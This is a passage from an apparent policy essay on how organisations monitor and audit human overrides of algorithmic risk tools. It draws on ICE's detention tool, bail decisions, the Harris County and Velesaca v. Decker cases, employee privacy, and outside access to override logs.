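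Managers can also meet a target for reducing overrides without changing anyone's decisions. In 2014 ICE's tool stopped recommending detention with bond for people at high risk of fleeing but low risk to the public. It left these cases to supervisors, whose decisions could no longer count as overrides. This was not the main reason ICE's override rate fell, because the share of cases without a recommendation fell overall, from 18.4% to 15.7%. But an organisation under pressure to reduce overrides could withhold recommendations in the kinds of cases where its staff tend to disagree with the tool.

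When an organisation discourages a type of decision, the ones its staff still make are sometimes better. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on the New York City Police Department, which began requiring more paperwork for street stops. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This suggests that they gave up their weaker stops. A lender that only counts overrides has no similar evidence of whether its loan officers are giving up weak overrides or sound ones. It would be better to treat an unusual override rate as a reason to read files, and to base any targets on the catch rate and false override rate in seeded cases.

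### Monitoring individual reviewers

Tracking individual reviewers can expose someone who is careless or prejudiced and let the organisation correct their decisions. But reviewers who know that someone is counting their overrides may stop disagreeing with the tool. ICE's officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman suggests that this may be because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. The officers may also have wanted to detain people. Koulish and Calvo found that officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low-risk, which fits a preference for harsher decisions. The bail judges who faced elections are better evidence that scrutiny can suppress overrides without improving results.

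Audits can add to the pressure to follow a tool's recommendations if they examine only overrides. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a 2024 inspector general's audit. Over two years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom its risk assessment tool had recommended detaining. Staff had not adequately justified 71% of the 266 releases that the auditors sampled. The auditors had good reason to want better explanations. But an officer who wrongly followed a recommendation to detain would not have appeared in that sample, so staff could conclude that detention is safer for their careers. Auditors can counter this by examining decisions that follow the tool just as closely.

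Monitoring also affects employees' privacy. A log of how long an officer spent on each file and which documents he opened records his working day in detail. Replacing his name with a code gives some protection, but under UK and EU law the record is still personal data if his employer can trace the code back to him. The lender should tell officers what it records and limit who can link the codes to names. It could delete the codes after a year, but many loans take longer than that to go bad, and without the codes nobody could compare officers' results on those loans.

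Organisations have good reason to keep audits separate from performance appraisal. Officers who expect the log to affect their pay have an incentive to accept doubtful recommendations, adjust an applicant's income to avoid an override, or write reasons that protect themselves. Any of these would make the log worse evidence about the tool. The ICO also says reviewers should be independent and their reporting lines should reflect this, which is hard to achieve if the manager responsible for the tool also decides their bonuses.

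The separation cannot be complete, because a lender that discovers discrimination has to stop it. One compromise is to give auditors coded records and managers only office-level results. The lender would identify an officer only if a blind second review found a serious pattern, such as the officer refusing applicants of one nationality whose files matched those of people he approved. Officers should know this rule in advance.

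### Override rates in court

People who challenge official decisions can also use override data. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local officials rejected the pretrial services department's recommendations to release defendants up to 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash-bail system violated the constitutional right to due process because its flawed procedures led to arbitrary decisions.

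The 66% figure was evidence about the officials. Showing that the recommendations were wrong would have required evidence about how defendants behaved after release. The figure alone could not prove arbitrariness either, since officials who studied every case carefully might have disagreed just as often. The courts had to consider how officials reached their decisions as well as how often they departed from the recommendations.

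The plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020) used ICE's own risk ratings in a similar way. They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. Hausman analysed the data for them and found that, between January 2013 and early June 2017, the office detained without bond 53% of people rated low risk for both danger and flight. From then until September 2019, it did so for 96% (310 of 322).

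ICE denied having such a policy. It said that staff considered each case individually, and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. This explains less well why it detained people whom its own tool rated a low danger. The tool's definition of low risk had changed several times, so the two groups may not be fully comparable, but the increase was probably too large for those changes to be the main cause.

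Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In a later motion, the NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group representing the plaintiffs, said ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

### Who can see the logs

According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the plaintiffs had this data only because the group had already sued ICE for it. Evans and Koulish spent more than six years on requests, appeals and a lawsuit to learn how the tool worked. At first the government said it had no records matching their requests for the tool's risk formulas. It eventually released summary results for 1.4 million assessments, along with detailed records for 2,500, including supervisors' decisions.

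ICE does not share its assessments of detainees with them or their lawyers. Evans and Koulish found that the tool treated anyone facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not included that ground in the law. The secrecy may have helped hide this error. An override log might not have exposed it, because staff who believed that the law required detention had no reason to override the tool.

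Even a person who can obtain her own record sees only one case, which cannot show whether an office treats similar people differently. To check that, an outsider needs the whole log, or at least good summaries of it. Freedom-of-information laws can help outsiders get these from public agencies but generally do not apply to private lenders or insurers. Outsiders can usually get those companies' logs only through a regulator or a court order, such as the one that required UnitedHealth to hand over documents.

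Organisations could publish useful figures without identifying anyone. The inspector general's table of only 12 numbers shows that ICE staff mostly overrode the tool to deny bond. Separate tables for each version of the tool would show whether a change in scoring had reduced the overrides. Outsiders looking for bias would also need figures by group. Hausman's data contained no demographic information, so he could not tell whether the 2017 change affected some nationalities or races more than others.
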